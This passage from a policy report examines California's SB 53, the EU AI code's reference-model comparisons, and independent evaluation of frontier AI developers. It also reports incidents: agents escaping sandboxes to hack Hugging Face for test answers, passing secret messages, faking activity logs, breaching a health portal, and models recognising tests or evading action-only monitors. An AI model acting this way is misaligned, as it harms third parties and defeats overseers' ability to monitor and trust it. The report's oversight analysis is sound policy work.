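| Don't let the Attorney General decide alone which developers the law covers | The Attorney General loses that power, and the Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Simplify three overlapping definitions | "Dangerous capabilities" becomes part of "catastrophic risk" |
| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, federal operations, public information and contributions that aren't material | Excludes the last three |
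| Replace the new transparency report with existing model cards and a high-level summary | The report remains, but a model card can serve as the report, and summaries of the risk assessments are enough |
| Don't define contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Contractors lose the protection |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
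| Allow flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports | The deadline stays, but developers can amend a report later |
| Give companies 60 days to fix a violation | No such period |
| Cover models by risk, not by the size of the developer | The strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in July |

The first two changes count as traced influence, as do the three exclusions and the use of model cards. Lawmakers went further on contractors than the associations had asked. The letter had suggested a separate term, "covered person," that would still protect contractors, but the final whistleblower rules in SB 53 don't protect an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw.

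Industry pressure may not fully explain the changes. Wiener had lost a bill to a veto a year earlier and needed the same governor's signature. Some of the changes also made the bill clearer, since three overlapping definitions would have been confusing.

The associations also lost on several points, most clearly on developer size. They wanted the law to cover small companies with powerful models, but the September changes moved it further from that. The $100 million threshold had not come from the associations. The committee noted that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had recently mentioned that figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. Here a single developer influenced the bill, but only in draft, because lawmakers later raised the figure.

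Anthropic supported the September version, telling lawmakers that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did. A company in that position gives up little by supporting such a law, which also stops competitors from saving money by disclosing less.

### The audits that lawmakers dropped

The 2030 audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The auditor would have had access to the necessary documents and sent the Attorney General a short summary. The committee compared the alternative to letting students grade their own exams. It added the audits despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Encode (2025), whose youth arm co-sponsored the bill, signed a letter supporting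 the version with audits.

On August 21, BSA (2025), a software association, wrote to the Assembly that the audits were premature. It argued that there were few established ways to choose a competent auditor, that auditors had no uniform standards to apply, and that they would see trade secrets. It recommended internal assessments instead. Fifteen days later, the bill no longer included the audits.

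This meets the test for traced influence. The industry had been making the same case against other California bills. In a coalition letter, TechNet (2025) asked for auditor requirements to be "fully deleted" from AB 1018, the automated decisions bill on which AdvaMed had also testified. The Consumer Technology Association objected to audits in SB 503, a health care bill, arguing in part that the audit industry was immature (CTA, 2025).

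The objection had some merit, since people who commented on a draft of the governor's expert report had also described the market for AI audits as immature. But the committee had set the start date at 2030 to give that market time to grow, and a legal requirement would have created customers for it. The experts' advice can't explain the deletion either, because they favored independent evaluation, but fear of another veto might explain it.

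BSA's members include OpenAI, whose chief executive had called for independent audits two years earlier. The letter gives the position of the whole association, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had changed its own.

Device makers took the opposite position in 1995, when they asked for private reviewers to take over work from a slow government agency. An AI developer that doesn't need anyone's approval faces no such delay, so an auditor only adds to its costs.

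The signed law still requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how far evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, concluded that enforcement now relied more on trust than on verification.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

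The September changes also narrowed the events that developers must report:

| Event | After the July changes | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
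| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

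A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

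BSA had objected to the rule on weights, giving the example of an employee who gains access through a clerical error and changes nothing. The complaint was fair, and lawmakers could have addressed it by exempting harmless mistakes. Instead, they required death or bodily injury, so a criminal group's theft of a model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt. BSA's request and the lawmakers' change count as traced influence, but the change went well beyond BSA's example.

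The new wording excludes most near misses from reporting, though device makers have to report theirs. Under SB 53, only the rule on deception clearly covers an event that has harmed nobody, and it applies only if the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. The governor's experts had noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, so the law leaves out part of what made those systems a useful example.

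### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

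The developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. This faster deadline doesn't apply to dangerous situations that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

BSA had complained that "discovering" was vague, because a company may suspect an incident days before it confirms one. The word stayed in the law, so people can honestly disagree about when a company discovered an incident, and the company has room to delay its report, as with device reports.

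Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review every developer's report but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Few people will see the reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary combines and anonymizes the reports and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets.

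Developers with over $500 million in revenue must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The July version of the bill would have required them to publish these assessments. The associations had warned that detailed disclosures could help attackers, which is a reasonable concern about security practices but a weaker reason for withholding the general results of a risk assessment. In September the associations objected even to the confidential summaries and called the three-month schedule unnecessary.

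When reports are secret, spotting patterns depends heavily on the office that receives them, as it did on the FDA with the nonpublic stapler reports. If California's officials miss a pattern, outsiders will have little chance of finding it from an anonymized annual total.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, down from $10 million in July. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The cut can't be traced to the associations' July letter, which didn't ask for lower fines because the bill had no figures when they wrote it. The September version also removed the July version's separate terms for unknowing, harmless violations, which had capped the fine at $10,000 and given first offenders 30 days to fix the violation. The single $1 million maximum replaced those terms, and the associations complained that a paperwork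 error could now cost that much.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the fine the committee describes applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model would therefore not face that fine for failing to report.

### When a federal rule can replace California's

SB 53 uses the phrase "substantially equivalent," which is also the FDA's standard for clearing a device, but SB 53 uses it to compare laws rather than to compare a new AI model with an older one.

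California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

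This differs from preemption because California decides whether the federal rule is good enough and can reverse that decision. Companies don't have to report the same incident under two sets of rules. The drawback for California is that the federal rule need not require companies to report to the state, so state officials could learn about an incident late, or only if a federal agency told them.

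### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The California committee found that the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly but set different reporting deadlines, with New York's giving developers 72 hours. New York's bill also had much higher fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

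Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws take effect in 2027, so for all of 2026 California's was the only one of the three in force.

A developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline for any incident that all three laws cover. A 72-hour report will often contain less information than a 15-day one, because the company may not yet know what went wrong. But it gives officials more time to act, and California already lets developers add information later.

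The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay." Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

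The act itself gives no number of days for these models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies them:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

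A developer that has signed the code should therefore report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has been injured, while California's law might never require it to report the same theft.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the reporting duty.

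## 2025 and 2026: Evaluating new models by comparison with earlier ones

The EU code of practice that sets deadlines for incident reports also lets a developer skip some checks on a new AI model if it is similar enough to an older one. The older model is used much like the predicate device in 510(k) clearance. Companies also make such comparisons when no law requires it, for example when they rate a new model as no riskier than the last.

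### Reference models in the EU code

The rule is in the code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has developers make the comparison separately for each type of risk. Every developer must consider at least four types: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

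An older model can be the "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. Its developer released it before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025. Alternatively, the developer has completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the weights.
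3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets another three:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. On relevant "light-weight benchmarks," the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
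3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as errors in measurement.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. If the smaller model qualifies, the company can skip:

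- an evaluation by independent outside experts before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards;
- updating its report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified;
- publishing a summary of that report.

The company still has to run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how the model met the criteria. The steps it can skip all involve outsiders, who might notice that the two models are less alike than the company thinks.

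In several ways the code is stricter than the device rules:

| | 510(k) clearance | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone assessed the older product's safety? | Often not | Yes, unless it was on the market before July 10, 2025 |
| Can a company cite a competitor's product? | Yes | Only if it has full information, including the weights |
| Can it cite a product with known safety problems? | Yes, unless the FDA or a court has ordered it off the market | Not if there are reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable |
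| Who decides that the products are similar? | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| What if the older product loses its status? | Later clearances could lose their legal basis, as AdvaMed warned | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped checks |

The main exception is the first condition, which repeats the grandfathering of 1976. A model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the code. This loophole is smaller than it was for devices, because a new model can't score noticeably higher than its reference. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so a company could use an old model to exempt a small, cheap one but not its next flagship.

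It is less clear whether chains can form, with a company skipping the outside evaluation of model B because it resembles model A, then using model B as the reference for model C. Model B probably doesn't qualify as a reference, because a reference has to have completed the "full" assessment and the code treats the skipped checks as parts of that assessment. But Samwald and colleagues don't explicitly rule it out. If the AI Office accepted model B, AI models could develop chains like those behind surgical mesh. The criteria also don't stop a company from using one reference for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, much as DePuy cited different hip implants for different features.

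The text of the code doesn't show who proposed the comparison rule, and without a written request from a developer, the rule doesn't count as traced influence. There is also a good reason for the rule besides lobbying. The drafters wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and an outside evaluator who spends a month on a cheaper copy of a tested model can't spend that month on a more dangerous one. The idea has also spread beyond the code. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, included a section on "similarly safe or safer models" in a sample safety framework that any company can copy.

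### How Anthropic carries conclusions forward

Under the code, a developer must do a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and again if something undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. Anthropic also has its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company's documents show how much a developer can rely on earlier models when it assesses a new one.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it also argued that this conclusion would apply to future models within a stated scope, which means those models would not need a fresh argument.

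Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also uses past models as evidence. It claims that experience with them makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) The report acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is the main weakness of arguing from predecessors.

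Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, came out on September 22. Anthropic did test the new model, but it based some of its conclusions on similarity to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier:

- On biological and chemical weapons, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. It still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below Anthropic's threshold for help with new types of weapon.
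- On AI research, it was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1.
- On misalignment, Anthropic kept the rating from its August risk report.

The conclusion about weapons is the best supported, because Anthropic measured the same weaknesses in both models. The misalignment rating needs more caution, since a new model can have new tendencies even when its abilities are familiar.

Opus 5.5 would probably not count as "similarly safe" on cyberattacks under the EU code. It met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card, so it could qualify only if the gains were minor. Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards through prompting.

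In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later it reported that the risk from Opus 5.5 "remains" low. Someone who read only the second card would see a stable rating and miss the recent increase.

Anthropic did something similar for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes that model's alignment risk update as a "delta," a statement of what has changed since the last assessment. Such updates save work and make changes easy to find, but readers must go back to earlier documents to learn how strong the original case was.

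### One test result, two baselines

Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported. The size of the improvement depends on which older model one picks:

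| Older model | Its rate | Rate for Mythos 5.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 3.1% | 92% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 6% |

Kovacs (2026) reports the improvement in the headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The headline is accurate and the improvement is impressive compared with Mythos 5, but almost nothing changed from Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks before Mythos 5.2. If the test had 1,000 scenarios, the two newer models would have broken the rules 31 and 33 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

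Both baselines are reasonable because Mythos 5 belongs to the same product line and Opus 5.5 was more recent. But neither comparison is enough to judge whether 3.1 percent is acceptable. That depends on what the model did with the credentials and how often people will run it in poorly secured environments.

The choice of reference model would matter even more if a regulator used this test to decide which later models could skip outside evaluation. A later model could pass this part of the comparison while breaking the rules in about 3.3 percent of scenarios if the reference were Opus 5.5, or in 39 percent if it were Mythos 5. The higher figure is more than 12 times the rate of Mythos 5.2. The EU code should prevent a developer from using Mythos 5 this way, because such a high rate is a reason to doubt that it is a safe reference, but the developer makes that judgment first. A rule that required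 comparison with the safest recent model, or that set a fixed limit, would leave developers less room to choose a convenient reference.

### How small increases could add up

In a hypothetical example, a company tests each new model in 1,000 scenarios. Its first model gets a full assessment and takes a forbidden action in 20 of them. The company decides that up to five additional failures are within the margin of error. This is reasonable for any single comparison, since two equally safe models could easily fail 20 and 25 times.

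Now suppose that each new model uses up the whole allowance:

| Model | Failures if each model is compared with the one before | Failures if each model is compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 25 | 25 |
| Third | 30 | 25 |
| Fifth | 40 | 25 |
| Seventh | 50 | 25 |

By the seventh model, the failure rate has risen from 2 percent to 5 percent, although no comparison showed a meaningful difference. If every model is compared with the same fixed reference, the failure rate can't go above 2.5 percent.

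This is a worst case. Developers also fix problems, and the fall from 39 percent to 3.3 percent in Anthropic's sandbox test is much larger than any of these increases. But new AI models come out quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to its system cards and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, a seventh model would come out about seven months after the first, whereas surgical mesh took decades to go through as many generations.

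A fixed reference has its own problem because it goes out of date, as the device predicates of 1976 did. A developer could avoid both problems by repeating the full assessment, with outside evaluators, after a set number of releases or once the total change since the last full assessment passes a limit.

### When a model suspects a test

The Institute of Medicine's main objection to 510(k) clearance was that nobody had evaluated most of the predicate devices. Comparing a new AI model with a fully tested one avoids this objection, but only if the tests measure how models behave in use. This is becoming harder to establish because models are increasingly likely to identify a situation as a test, and may then behave differently.

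The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In Anthropic's tests, the model expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic said this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

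A second hypothetical shows how this can mislead. Two models each break a rule in 1 percent of the scenarios they suspect are tests and in 5 percent of the others. They differ only in how often they suspect a test.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test in | 20% of test scenarios | 90% of test scenarios |
| Breaks the rule in testing | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Breaks the rule in ordinary use, if it suspects nothing | 5% | 5% |

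The newer model looks three times as safe, although customers would see no difference, because it more often suspects that it is being tested. If both models suspected this equally often, the scores would still understate the real rate of unsafe behavior, but the comparison would be fair.

An outsider can't tell from the 96 percent figure alone whether Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It might also suspect tests during ordinary work and behave just as well there.

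The AI Security Institute found that the obvious remedy, monitoring models in actual use as a registry follows patients with hip implants, is also getting harder. Models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did.

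The EU code addresses part of the problem by requiring developers to use methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's August risk report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Neither step establishes how much a developer should adjust a score, so the safety margin the code requires remains a matter of judgment.

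### Who evaluates, who pays and who controls access

Because SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, a company in the United States largely decides who can examine its models and what they see.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access so that it could find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer matters for comparing models, because faster progress means that each new model may differ more from its predecessor. METR's website also lists a brief outside inquiry it conducted into an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

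The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

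METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The choice of baseline also mattered. Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index showed a speedup of 1.9 times, but this fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

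In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends." This was little reassurance, because if the trend is accelerating, a model can be in line with it even as progress doubles in speed.

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a legitimate safety concern, though a company would want to keep that information from its competitors anyway.

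METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Surgeons who searched MAUDE for stapler failures had no warning that most of the reports were missing.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

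The public statement was literally consistent with that estimate, but it hid how close the figure was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the private report, METR would have had much less basis for challenging the company's wording.

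Critics doubt that such an arrangement can restrain a company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

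METR's published reviews suggest that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear. But two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR also criticized the August report in November.

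Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The FDA makes the final decision after private reviewers assess a device, but no regulator does so after METR evaluates a model. Anthropic decides whether to release the model, what the public can read and whether METR can evaluate its models again. An evaluator that depends on the company for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even without being paid.

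More evaluators would reduce this dependence. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A test that another group can repeat is especially useful when the first group can't publish its evidence.

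But the pool of experts is small. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) urge California to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier models. They disclose that one of them has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives incident reports, and that one of their advisers has since moved to OpenAI. This doesn't mean their advice was biased, but a state looking for evaluators with no ties to developers might struggle to find enough.

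The EU code gives outside evaluators firmer terms. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer. If they examine a model after its release and follow the rules for responsible disclosure, the developer can't retaliate and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But they have no right to examine a model that the developer considers "similarly safe or safer."

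## 2026: Incidents that the new reporting rules did not reach

SB 53, California's reporting law for frontier AI developers, took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, and state officials said the law did not cover the incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks to get a true measurement of their abilities. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped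 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

On August 10, California lawmakers held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

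In this case the public still found out quickly. OpenAI's announcement came well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows, counting from when the company made the connection, and it was public, whereas SB 53 reports are confidential. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and Hugging Face had the skills to catch an intruder. If the victim had been less capable, the public might have had to rely on OpenAI to find the problem and choose to disclose it.

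### Three definitions applied to one event

When California was writing its law, nobody had an agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted this in July 2025 and used a broad working definition that included near misses. The legal definitions are narrower, and they give different answers for the Hugging Face attack:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? |
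|---|---|---|
| US device rule (as an analogy) | A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | Probably, if the next target could be a hospital |
| SB 53 | Death, injury or a catastrophe, or deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, according to the state, though this is open to argument |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights law | Disputed, but OpenAI told the regulator |

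The device rule covers products on sale, not software in a company's own tests, so the comparison is loose. The models clearly malfunctioned, since they did something far outside their task. OpenAI would then have had to consider what would happen if they did it again. Another attack on Hugging Face would probably not injure anyone, but an attack on a hospital's network could. A regulator would probably require a report if it considered everything the models might plausibly attack, but might not if it considered only the same target. Either way, OpenAI could not have dismissed the event just because nobody was hurt.

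**SB 53.** Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the law to the attack soon after OpenAI's announcement. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that didn't occur. The fourth is deception, and it has three conditions:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* Arnold and Llerena considered this uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside inquiry later found that they had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This condition now looks much easier to meet.
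- *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.* OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception or attacks on real companies, so Arnold and Llerena thought the event arguably qualified. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording of the exclusion is narrower than that.
- *The event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

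That last point can reasonably be disputed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The OpenAI models did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. Without the condition, which lawmakers added when they narrowed the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the condition because officials often can't tell whether an event shows a higher risk until they have the details that a report is meant to provide.

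Even a mandatory report would not have given California much information, since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. OpenAI's public announcement included more than that.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), but the act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. It's not obvious that stealing test answers from a company does "serious harm to property." In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that the definition covers the attack. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that the duty might not cover similar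 events in future.

The act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Tests in real-world conditions aren't exempt, but it is unclear how the act applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems, according to MLex (2026).

### What the outside inquiry could examine

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

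OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood to work at its offices for a total of six days, according to their summary, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let the researchers use its models heavily to analyze them. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This compares well with METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed, from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

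Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found an unauthorized shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they concentrated on the last week. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims, according to Redwood Research.

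Some of these limits were sensible. Three people with six days on site can't audit a whole company, and OpenAI was still investigating. The researchers produced a detailed account of how the models behaved, which was their main question.

But no independent party has publicly answered the questions a regulator would ask. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed what the public still needed to know, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and whether it had secured the test properly. The inquiry did not cover most of this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, praised the researchers' work but said it had not addressed OpenAI's "organizational failures."

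An FDA inspector can visit a device factory and look for events the company failed to report. California's emergency office has no comparable role under SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the attack. His investigation could get further because he doesn't need to be invited to conduct it.

METR has since called for deeper investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by independent researchers. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

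### How long companies took to tell anyone

Several other incidents came to light in the months after the attack, often well after they had happened.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

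Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta recount that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

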